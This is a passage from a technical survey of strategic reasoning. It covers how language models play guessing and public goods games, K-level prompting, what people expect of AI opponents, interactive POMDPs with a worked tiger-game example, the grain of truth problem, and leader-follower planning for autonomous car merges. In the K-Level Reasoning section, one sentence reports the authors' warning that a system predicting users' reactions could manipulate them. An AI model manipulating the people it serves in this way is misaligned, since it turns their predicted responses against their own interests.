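A model's apparent level also depends on how the prompt describes the other players. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-thirds guessing game against humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them guessed clearly lower against AI. Their typical guess was 20 against humans, which is close to level 2, and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose typical guess was 50 in all three versions.

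Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned from their training data how people usually play this game and that computers are supposed to be rational. In most of the 21 models, the typical guess was the same against "other AI models" as against models "like you", though the averages were slightly lower against models "like you". Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that how the prompt describes the opponent affects cooperation too. In a repeated game where players contribute to a common pot, four models changed how much they cooperated when told they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

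In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested whether models judge human opponents correctly. They described the participants of earlier guessing experiments to five models (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini) and asked each for a guess. Nagel's students had averaged 36.7, so a guess of about two-thirds of that, 24.5, would have won. The models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, so all of them overestimated how deeply the students reasoned, although the two GPT models were close. The models did adjust their guesses to the opponent. Gemini averaged 23.3 against first-year economics students and 7.4 against the audience of a game theory conference. The winning numbers were about 19.5 and 12.7, so it adjusted in the right direction but too far.

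Small changes of wording also had large effects. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against Nagel's students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which corresponds to a drop from level 2 to level 1.

### Whether models change level as a game goes on

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that training ties a fixed level to each kind of game, and that a model keeps this level from round to round. The June 2026 working draft covers only Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo's main evidence comes from a public goods game with ten rounds. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91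 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give for various average contributions by the rest of the group, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, much like the answers of people who cooperate if others do. But in every setting except one, it still contributed in the last round, even though the prompt announced the end and there was no longer any goodwill to protect.

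This is good evidence that the models don't play like people, but weaker evidence that they hold a fixed level. Contributing nothing is the best response at every level from 1 up, so you can't infer a player's level from contributions in this game either. The models also played in groups of copies of themselves. People often give less after seeing others free-ride, and nobody in a group of steady contributors has that reason to give less.

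The result may not apply to larger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by F. M. Affonso, with 25 models and 38 games, in which larger models do stop cooperating in the last round. Small models seem to be poor stand-ins for people in other repeated games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, with people, and none matched the human rate of cooperation.

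### Making a model simulate its opponents

A designer can also build the levels into the program that prompts the model. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this by having the model predict its opponents' moves before it chooses its own. At K = 1, the program gives the model the rules and the results so far and asks for a move. At K = 2, it first opens a separate session for each opponent, supplies that opponent's past moves and asks the model what the player will do next. It then adds these predictions to the prompt and asks for the model's own move. At K = 3, each simulated opponent first receives K = 1 predictions of what everyone else will do. K is one higher than the usual level because K = 1 involves no prediction of other players' moves.

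With two players, this takes one extra call to the model per decision at K = 2 and two at K = 3. The number grows quickly with more players. With five players, K = 2 takes four extra calls, one for each opponent. K = 3 takes 20, because each of those four calls requires four more to simulate the players that opponent faces.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly with GPT-4 at K = 2. In a ten-round guessing game with a multiplier of 0.8, it won 65% of rounds on average across different opponents, compared with 16% for a plain prompt and 41% for the best of the simpler prompting methods. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive ten days, it lasted 9.0 days on average instead of 6.5. It won 59% of negotiations over a pile of goods, compared with 39% for a plain prompt and 54% for a prompt to reason step by step. The method used about 125,000 tokens (short pieces of text)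 per guessing game instead of 15,000. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because having the model repeatedly criticise and revise its own answer used even more tokens and won only 37% of rounds.

The measured depth of GPT-4's first guesses was 0.25 with a plain prompt, 1.18 at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 3, close to the intended 0, 1 and 2. K = 3 won more rounds than K = 2 against K = 2 opponents (60% versus 52%), but slightly fewer against plainly prompted opponents (77% versus 82%). These differences are small and come from ten games each, but they fit the idea that a player should reason exactly one step deeper than its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two K = 1 players cooperated in all ten games, while two K = 3 players defected in all ten, which left both worse off.

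The method may help newer models less. In simulated social situations, it clearly improved Llama 3.1 70B's scores but not GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that predicts users' reactions in this way could manipulate them if its goals conflict with theirs.

### What people expect of an AI opponent

Most tests have models play other models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) is one of the few that use records of human play instead, but the people in those records weren't responding to an AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, first with other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Students who could solve the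 two-player version were especially likely to pick 0 against the models.

Eleven students picked 0 against the models. Six explained that the models could reason their way to 0, and four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) had picked 50. The students were wrong about the models but still won, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

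Some of the drop may come from practice, because every student faced the models last. In one session, students also played the matching game against people before all the other guessing games. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in guesses of zero remains about as large but is also uncertain in the smaller sample.

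In a 2021 study of social dilemmas by Karpus and colleagues, cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human partner, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people knowingly play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and another 54 play against each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Without communication, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference.

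With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The gap was borderline significant overall and not significant in the last three games alone. The experiment had no silent games between people, so it can't show whether the 49% reflects reluctance to cooperate with machines.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used when they could chat every round. Against another person, the most common was tit-for-tat (40% of players), which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Another 15% always cooperated. Against GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat disappeared and 40% always cooperated. These players may not have trusted GPT-5.2 unconditionally, because it rarely defected first, and tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves as long as the partner cooperates.

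### Guessing what a person expects

An AI that has to guess what a person expects of it therefore can't assume that the person is right about it, and it can't infer the expectation from a single choice. A student who picks 0 may expect a ruthless reasoner or a generous partner. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the first student would expect defection and the second would expect cooperation. Similarly, someone who defects may expect defection, or may expect cooperation and plan to exploit it. The AI should keep several possibilities open and look for moves that distinguish them.

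It can also ask people to explain their reasoning, since the students' explanations separated two expectations that their guesses could not. But some of what people say is more reliable than the rest. Anwar and Georgalos found that people almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

Expectations also change with experience, so an estimate from a first encounter can soon be out of date. In the games without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, even though GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous one.

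A model's score in a one-shot game is a poor guide to how it will behave in a longer interaction. The score measures how a model responds to a given assumption about its opponent, while a longer interaction also requires it to notice when the assumption is wrong. In Zhang and Sarkar's demand game, models that replied correctly more than 80% of the time when told their opponent's level of reasoning almost never replied correctly when they had to infer it. A single round also can't show how a model reacts after a partner defects. Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence that GPT-4 tends not to forgive a partner who defects even once, which would matter a great deal to a person who defects by mistake.

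## Interactive POMDPs: planning with beliefs about beliefs

In a long interaction, each player has to estimate what the other believes and keep revising that estimate as both act and observe. An ordinary POMDP doesn't include these estimates, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for agents that pursue their own goals, which may conflict.

### What an I-POMDP contains

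Ella's I-POMDP has six components.

| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interactive states, IS | Every pairing of a physical state with a model of Walter |
| Joint actions, A | Every pairing of an action by Ella with an action by Walter |
| Transition function, T | The probability that a joint action turns one physical state into another |
| Observations, Ω | What Ella might see or hear |
| Observation function, O | The probability of each observation, given the joint action and the new physical state |
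| Reward function, R | Ella's reward for each joint action in each interactive state |

The main change from a POMDP is in the interactive states. A model of Walter has three parts: his observations, a rule that turns them into probabilities for his actions, and a description of how he comes to observe things. Models are of two kinds. In a sub-intentional model, Walter has no beliefs or goals. He might choose actions at random, choose them with fixed but unknown frequencies, or follow a simple machine with a few internal states. In an intentional model, he has beliefs and preferences and acts optimally given them. This model consists of his current belief and his "frame", which is everything else that matters to his decision, such as his possible actions, how good his hearing is and what he wants. Two intentional models can share a frame and differ only in Walter's current belief.

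Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the agents autonomous by assuming that Ella can't directly observe or change Walter's model. She can still influence his beliefs by doing something whose effects he can see, such as edging her car south. Her rewards usually depend only on the physical state, but the definition allows them to depend on Walter's model too, so a designer could reward her for what he believes.

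Walter's belief may itself be about Ella's belief, and so on without end. Infinitely nested beliefs are generally not computable, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build a finite version from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and solves an ordinary POMDP, treating the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, a level-l agent can consider models at every level below l, as well as sub-intentional models.

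### Updating a belief about a belief

After each turn, Ella updates the probability of every interactive state. For each one she considered possible before the turn, she takes these steps:

1. She solves the model of Walter to predict his action. An intentional model has him take his best action, or choose evenly among several that are equally good.
2. She uses both actions to predict the new physical state.
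3. She lists what Walter might then have observed, with the probability of each observation.
4. She updates the belief inside the model, as Walter would on making that observation.

She then multiplies the probability of each result by the probability of what she herself observed, and rescales the results. If e is Ella's action, w is Walter's, o is her observation and v is his, the new probability of physical state s′ and model m′ is

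b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · Pr(w | m) · T(s′ | s, e, w) · Pr(v | s′, e, w) · Pr(o | s′, e, w)

The sum runs over all earlier states s and models m, and over every action w and observation v that would turn m into m′. If the model of Walter contains a model of Ella, step 4 requires the same procedure one level down, and the recursion stops at level 0. Ella doesn't have to remember what happened earlier, because her current belief contains everything in her past observations relevant to her decision.

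The value of a belief is the most that Ella can expect to earn from it:

U(b) = max over e of [ Σ b(s, m) · Pr(w | m) · R(s, e, w) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, e) · U(b′) ]

The first sum is her expected reward this turn, averaged over what Walter might do. The second is the value of the beliefs she may hold next turn, with γ as the weight on later rewards. The value of her action therefore depends on the immediate reward, what the action lets her learn, and how it changes what Walter will believe and do. With finite nesting, applying this equation repeatedly converges on a single solution, as it does for an ordinary POMDP.

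### One update in the tiger game

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-player tiger game, Ella and Walter face the same two doors as before, with the same rewards (10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening) and the same 85% accuracy of growls. Each player's reward depends only on the tiger's position and that player's own action, but if either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn. A player who listens also has a 90% chance of correctly hearing what the other player did. A door creaks when opened, and listening makes no sound.

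Suppose neither player knows where the tiger is, and Ella knows that Walter doesn't know. She listens. Walter would lose 45 on average by opening a door at even odds, so she predicts with certainty that he will listen too. The tiger then stays where it is, and Walter hears a growl that makes him 85% sure of one side. Ella doesn't know which growl he heard, so she must consider four possibilities. She herself hears a growl from the left and silence.

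| Tiger | Walter hears | Walter's belief that it is on the left | Probability before Ella's observation | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Growl from left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Growl from right | 15% | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Growl from left | 85% | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Growl from right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first probability in the top row is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Ella's observation has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying each row's first probability by the figure for that tiger location and dividing by the total, 0.45, gives the last column. The silence makes no difference because Ella was already certain that Walter would listen.

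Adding the top two rows shows that Ella is now 85% sure the tiger is on the left, just as she would be if she were playing alone. Adding the first and third rows shows a 74.5% chance that Walter also thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left. An ordinary POMDP has no place to store that second number. The number doesn't affect Ella's next prediction, because Walter will listen again whichever side he is 85% sure of. But after more growls he may be confident enough to open a door, and then his belief matters to her.

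### How Walter's next action changes Ella's

Suppose Ella hears a second growl from the left and silence. She is now 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, and she has two turns left. If she opens the door on the right, she earns 6.7 on average. The tiger then moves, so her best choice on the last turn is to listen, which brings the total to 5.7. If she listens first, there is an 83% chance of a third growl from the left. That would make her more than 99% sure, and she could open the door on the right on the last turn for an average reward of 9.4. If the growl comes from the right, she listens again. This plan earns 6.6 on average, so she should listen first.

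That calculation assumes Walter also listens. If he is about to open a door, the tiger will move and the growls Ella has heard will be worthless. Listening twice then earns her −2, while opening the right door immediately still earns 5.7. With the game's payoffs, she should stop waiting once she thinks the chance that he will open a door is above about 8%.

If Ella treated Walter as noise, she would assume the same chance of him opening a door on every turn, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set at 20%. She would need a third growl to become 97% sure of the tiger's location, because the tiger might have moved between growls. With two turns left, she would then open the door at once, even if Walter was sure to listen. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's own three-turn example, Ella starts with no idea what Walter believes. One round of listening lowers her estimate of the chance that he will open a door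 next turn from 20% to 3.4%.

Modelling Walter also lets Ella make better use of a creak. The creak suggests that he has just opened a door, so the tiger has probably moved and he no longer knows where it is. He is therefore unlikely to open another door for the next two turns. Two new growls from the same side are then enough for her to open the opposite door, even if they contradict what she believed before the creak.

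The advantage over the noise model depends on the length of the game. A one-turn game gives no advantage, because what the other player does makes no difference. With two turns, Ella gains by anticipating that Walter plays differently on the last turn. She also gains from tracking his beliefs, but only if there are three or more turns. Her task in this example is still easier than it would be with a real stranger, because she already knows Walter's payoffs, how well he hears and how far ahead he plans.

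### Why exact solution is intractable

If the agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a level-l I-POMDP requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With 100 models, that is roughly 100 POMDPs at level 1, 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3. Each POMDP is itself hard to solve. Planning a fixed number of turns ahead is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. With no limit on the number of turns, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

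Restricting Ella to M models is already an approximation. Walter's belief about the tiger can be any number from 0 to 1, so a level-1 belief needs a curve over that range for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proves that such beliefs have no general finite description, because the curves can have any shape.

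The number of possible futures also grows quickly. In the tiger game, Ella has three actions and six possible observations, so she could hold any of 18 beliefs after one turn, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. Researchers call this the curse of history. The curse of dimensionality is the corresponding problem with the number of states and models.

### What the approximations give up

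In their interactive particle filter, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz replace the full belief with a limited sample of guesses, called particles. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may be another set of particles. The filter solves each model to predict an action, computes what the other agent might have observed, and updates the nested belief. It weights the results by how well they fit both agents' observations, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. As the number of particles grows, the result approaches the exact belief.

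The particle filter is much faster than dividing the belief space into a regular grid. With 500 particles or grid points, one update in the level-1 tiger game took 0.15 seconds instead of 22 seconds. At level 2, it took about two and a half minutes instead of 35 minutes. The computers were slow by today's standards, but the ratio between the two levels is still informative. Going one level deeper made the filter almost a thousand times slower because the number of particles grows exponentially with the level.

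Sampling also introduces errors into the plan. In two-turn level-1 tiger games, the worst plan made with 100 particles earned 5.6 less than the optimum, while using 1,000 particles eliminated the loss. In three-turn games, the worst losses were 4.4 with 100 particles and 2.8 with 1,000. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results, allowing a loss of 42 in the two-turn game even with 1,000 particles. Beyond level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found no useful guarantee, because a small error in estimating the other agent's belief can completely change its predicted action, and the planning agent's own plan may then be as bad as any possible plan.

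The particle filter doesn't remove the curse of history. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce it by also sampling future observations, which let them plan seven turns ahead in the tiger game in 12 minutes. Without this sampling, the program ran out of memory at five turns. Sampling helps less when there are few observations. In a larger problem, where a drone searched for a target that could move around nine sectors, planning four turns ahead took two hours.

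*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) simplifies the model of the other agent instead. Its framework, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that the other agent sees the true state of the world and believes that everyone else does too. It predicts that agent's behaviour with a nested MDP, a series of ordinary MDPs in which each level responds to a mixture of the levels below, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. The planner solves this series in advance and then needs beliefs only about the physical state. The computation needed to predict the other agent grows in proportion to the number of levels instead of exponentially. Hoang and Low also prove that the loss from a wrong prediction is at most proportional to the size of the error.

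I-POMDP Lite can't model the other agent as mistaken or uncertain about the world. In the tiger game, it would assume that Walter knows where the tiger is and opens the prize door every turn, when he actually starts by listening. Ella also couldn't plan to tell or show him anything, because she would assume he had nothing left to learn about the world. The assumption is safer when everyone has good sensors, as Hoang and Low argue, but a model that makes it can't represent a driver who hasn't noticed another car.

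Hoang and Low tested their planner, I-POMDP Lite, against an approximate I-POMDP planner in a competitive game with 10 states. The I-POMDP planner took 177 seconds to plan two steps ahead and ran out of memory at three, while I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps ahead in 24 seconds. Against an opponent with limited sight, which is what the I-POMDP planner assumed, I-POMDP Lite scored 17.4 on average and the I-POMDP planner scored 13.3. Hoang and Low attribute the difference partly to the longer look-ahead. However, I-POMDP Lite scored 15.2 when it planned only one step ahead, so the longer look-ahead explains at most part of its lead.

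Neural amortised inference moves much of the computation to a training phase. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* by Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trains a network at each level to suggest likely explanations of the behaviour observed so far. The program then checks only those suggestions against the full I-POMDP model. In one test, a simulated agent called Alice tries to put two particular blocks together, and Bob tries to help or hinder her. An observer has to infer which, and this requires inferring what Bob thinks Alice is trying to do. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and Bob's two possible aims give 90 hypotheses. Checking six of them was about as accurate as checking all 90.

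The network that suggested Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but it only needed to usually include the correct explanation among its suggestions. In a second test, with three simulated cars at a junction, nine hypotheses were nearly as good as the full 72 for predicting a car's next action. The actions to predict included honking at a driver who seemed not to have noticed another car. A network trained to predict actions directly never predicted a honk correctly.

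These results show that the shortcut reproduces the I-POMDP's answers, but not that those answers are right about people, because Jha and colleagues generated both the training and the test behaviour with simulated planners. They also went no deeper than level 2 reasoning. Checking only a few hypotheses made the estimates of uncertainty less accurate, which matters if a planner needs to act cautiously when it is unsure. *NestRL* (2026) goes further by replacing the explicit belief update with a learned summary of the interaction, as part of a method for training agents level by level.

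### Why a shallower agent can't represent a deeper one

Faster inference doesn't remove the limit on depth. A level-1 Ella can model Walter only as a level-0 or sub-intentional agent. If he is at level 2, his reasoning relies on a model of a level-1 Ella, including her beliefs about him. To represent his reasoning correctly, she would have to represent that model of herself, which would make her at least a level-3 agent. Alon and colleagues conclude that a shallower agent can't, in general, correctly infer the intentions of a deeper one.

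Ella can't detect this from Bayesian updating alone, because updating only shifts probability among the models she already has, and their probabilities always add up to 1. A model that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If every model is wrong, the probability moves to whichever one fits best, and more evidence can make her more confident in it.

Ella initially gave Walter a 40% chance of being an order-0 driver, who edges north 80% of the time, and a 60% chance of being an order-1 driver, who does so 20% of the time. Suppose that he really edges north 60% of the time, for reasons that neither model captures. After 50 meetings, she will typically have seen him go north 30 times and south 20 times. Each move north multiplies the odds in favour of order 0 by four, and each move south divides them by four, so the ten extra northward moves multiply the odds by about a million. Ella is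 now practically certain that Walter is an order-0 driver who goes north 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

A wrong model can also predict perfectly until the situation changes. Order-0 and order-2 drivers both go north, so Ella may conclude that Walter takes the smoother verge without considering her. If she then signals early that she is going north, she will expect him to go north anyway, but a driver who thinks about what she will do may move south to let her pass. Her model would then fail just when she is relying on it to try something new. An agent that reasons more deeply than she does can also exploit the mistake by deliberately acting as one of her models predicts.

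Ella could still predict Walter without representing his reasoning. One of her sub-intentional models might happen to behave exactly as he does, such as going south whenever she signals north. She would then predict his actions correctly despite being wrong about why he takes them. Her ability to predict him depends on whether her prior includes his behaviour, however deep the reasoning behind it.

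### The grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer made this requirement precise in 1993. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually follows. In an infinitely repeated game, players who meet this condition and keep playing best responses to their updated beliefs learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium. A somewhat weaker condition, absolute continuity, is also enough. It requires a player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually played.

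It is hard for both players to meet the condition at once. Suppose Ella and Walter each list the strategies the other might follow. Ella's best response to her list may not be on Walter's, so he adds it. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, this changes his beliefs and therefore his best response, which may be missing from her list. If she adds it, her best response may change in turn. A satisfactory set of strategies has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

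In finitely nested I-POMDPs, at most one of two players can have a correct intentional model of the other, because each player can model the other only at levels below its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi thought Kalai and Lehrer's result made approximately optimal play seem achievable, but they left open whether the result applies to their framework.

Small solutions are easy to find. If each player's list contains only the other's strategy in one Nash equilibrium, both priors are correct, but the players have nothing to learn. Several researchers proved that various richer sets were impossible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow, along with the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that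 programs can consult to predict programs that also consult it, including themselves. The oracle makes the players' predictions consistent by choosing a fixed point that they all know.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gave a complete proof. Their strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can get closer and closer to the right answer but can't compute how close it has come. The result shows that two Bayesian players can consistently reason about each other without a fixed difference in reasoning depth, but it doesn't yet provide a planner that engineers could use in a car.

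Leike and colleagues point out that even players with a correct prior may never learn to play well if they don't know the rules of the game and always choose the best action under their current beliefs. Players do better with Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acting for a while as though it were true. In the computable games these researchers study, players who do this come close to a Nash equilibrium.

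A prior can lack a grain of truth for reasons unrelated to depth. The I-POMDP planner in Hoang and Low's experiment assumed that its opponent had limited sight. Against an opponent that saw everything, the planner's average score fell from 13.3 to −37.9, while I-POMDP Lite scored 24.7. The opponent reasoned no more deeply than before, but the planner's prior had no model of an opponent with such good information. Hoang and Low suggest that overestimating what an opponent can see is safer than underestimating it. Approximation can cause the same problem, because a particle filter that starts with 500 guesses may not include the true model, or may lose it when it resamples.

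Including a very simple model that gives every action a reasonable chance is a partial safeguard. If Ella had included a model in which Walter chooses his verge by tossing a coin, a record of 30 norths and 20 souths would be about 68 times more likely under that model than under the order-0 model. She couldn't use the coin-tossing model to decide which verge to take, but its growing probability would give her a reason to stop trusting the other models.

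## Planning that counts on a predicted human response

Tracking what another driver believes is usually too slow for a car that has to replan several times a second. A faster approach is to predict only how the driver will respond to each movement the car could make, then choose the movement with the best predicted result. This is leader-follower planning, in which one agent chooses first and counts on the other's best response. Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg game.

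### Three planners at one merge

Suppose an autonomous car on a slip road has to move into Walter's lane before its own lane ends. Lin and Tian (2025) describe this as a classic two-player game in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, with little time and a driver who might not yield. The car can merge or wait, and Walter can slow down to yield or keep his speed. Each cell shows the car's payoff first, then Walter's.

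| | Walter yields | Walter keeps his speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The simplest planner forecasts Walter's path, then plans around it. He has been driving at a steady speed, so the planner forecasts that he will continue, and the car waits. In light traffic, a gap soon appears. In dense traffic, the drivers behind Walter also keep their speed, because nothing has given them a reason to slow down. The car can wait forever, because the others would make room only if it started to merge, and it won't start until there is room. More accurate forecasts wouldn't help, since every forecast so far has been correct.

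Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) also expect it at left turns across traffic and in narrow passages. *JPPD* (2026) points out that a fixed forecast can contradict the plan it is meant to support. If the car did merge, Walter would probably brake, so the forecast that ruled out merging would be wrong.

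A second planner looks for a simultaneous equilibrium, and here there are three. In one, the car merges and Walter yields. In another, the car waits and Walter keeps his speed. In the third, both randomise, with the car merging one time in eleven and Walter keeping his speed one time in six. As on the narrow road, we can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) simulated two cars at a crossroads. Their equilibrium planner tries every pair of accelerations and picks the pair with the lowest combined cost, counting the collision risk once. The form of the costs guarantees that this pair is an equilibrium. When both cars started from a standstill, both yielded and neither crossed. When one was already moving at 0.4 metres per second, they crossed one after the other.

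The leader-follower planner works out Walter's best response to each of the car's options. If the car merges, he does better by yielding (0 instead of −10), and if it waits, he does better by keeping his speed (1 instead of 0). Given those responses, the car gets 2 from merging and 0 from waiting, so it merges. In Kataria and colleagues' simulation, making one car the leader also settled who went first. But Walter hasn't agreed to be the follower. If he thinks he is the leader, he will keep his speed and expect the car to wait. When Kataria and colleagues made both cars leaders, one gave way anyway, but the car can't count on Walter to do the same.

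### Computing a plan through the other driver's response

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a real planner can't list every response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* by learning what a human driver wants and then calculating how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. An extended version by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describes the full game that this method simplifies, in which neither driver knows the other's goals and each can try to influence the other. Sadigh (2017) writes in her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, that no known method solves that game for continuous movements and that people don't solve such games in everyday tasks either.

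The first step is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The human's reward R_H is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the road edges, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to other cars. As in quantal response, the method assumes that the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to e^(R_H). It uses recordings of one person in a driving simulator and finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

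The planner then solves one optimisation inside another. If x is the current state, u_R the car's plan and u_H the human's, the human's predicted response is

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where R_R is the car's own reward. To improve a plan step by step, the planner needs the gradient, which shows how R_R changes when the plan changes slightly:

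dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the change, and the second is its effect through the human's response. The last factor is hard to calculate because u_H* has no formula of its own. However, at the human's best response, a small change in u_H no longer improves R_H, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This must remain true as u_R changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to u_R and rearranging gives

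∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The planner can compute both second derivatives from the learned reward.

For example, suppose the car moves a metres into Walter's lane and he slows down by b metres per second. He dislikes braking and dislikes having a car closer than he has made room for, so his reward is −b² − (a − b)². Its second derivative in b is −4 and its cross derivative in a and b is 2, so he slows by an extra 0.5 metres per second for each extra metre, and his best response is b = a/2. If the car's reward is a − 2(a − b)², the three planners choose different distances.

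| Planner | Distance moved in | Car's reward if Walter responds | Car's reward if he doesn't react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that Walter won't slow down | 0.25 m | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 0.5 m | 0.38 | 0 |
| Leader-follower | 1 m | 0.5 | −1 |

The leader-follower planner earns the most if Walter responds and loses the most if he doesn't notice the car.

Sadigh and colleagues' planner uses model predictive control: it looks only a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from wherever both cars are. Replanning lets it correct for a driver who hasn't slowed as predicted, but each new plan assumes that the driver will respond as predicted from then on. The search is also local, so it can miss a better plan that differs greatly from the one it started with.

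The planner produced moves such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals, and some of them also influenced people in simulator tests. In the main experiments, though, the researchers had built the desired effect into the car's reward function, for instance by penalising the car when the human drove fast.

### What a wrong prediction costs

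A planner that predicts a single response effectively assumes that Walter will yield with certainty. If he fails to yield with probability p, merging is worth

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

on average. Waiting is worth 0, so merging pays only when p is below one in six, or about 16.7%. At 10% it is worth 0.8, and at 20% it loses 0.4.

A car that followed this rule could have a near-collision in almost one merge in six, so −10 is far too mild a penalty for real traffic. With a penalty of −1,000, the car would merge only if p were below 1 in 501. If the slip road is about to end and waiting is worth −1, the threshold under the original penalty of −10 rises to 1 in 4.

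*A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) notes that game-theoretic planners typically treat the follower's best response as known exactly. Its overtaking planner also uses data on how real drivers depart from the predicted response. Mustafa and colleagues instead use a neural network trained on recorded traffic to generate several possible responses to each candidate plan, and estimate the collision risk from these. They argue that planners that predict responses to their own plans can otherwise become too aggressive, because they implicitly rely on others getting out of the way.

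Sampling can still miss the rare response that matters most. If Walter has a 10% chance of not yielding, there is a 35% chance that ten independent samples will all show him yielding. Mustafa and colleagues' network also considers only the most likely next movements at each step. The researchers then spread each sampled position into a smooth distribution, which restores some of the uncertainty but may not recover a manoeuvre that the samples missed. Recorded traffic can also bias the network's predictions. People often merge because they have seen another driver slow down, so the data may exaggerate how often merging causes drivers to slow down.

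### Testing how a driver reacts

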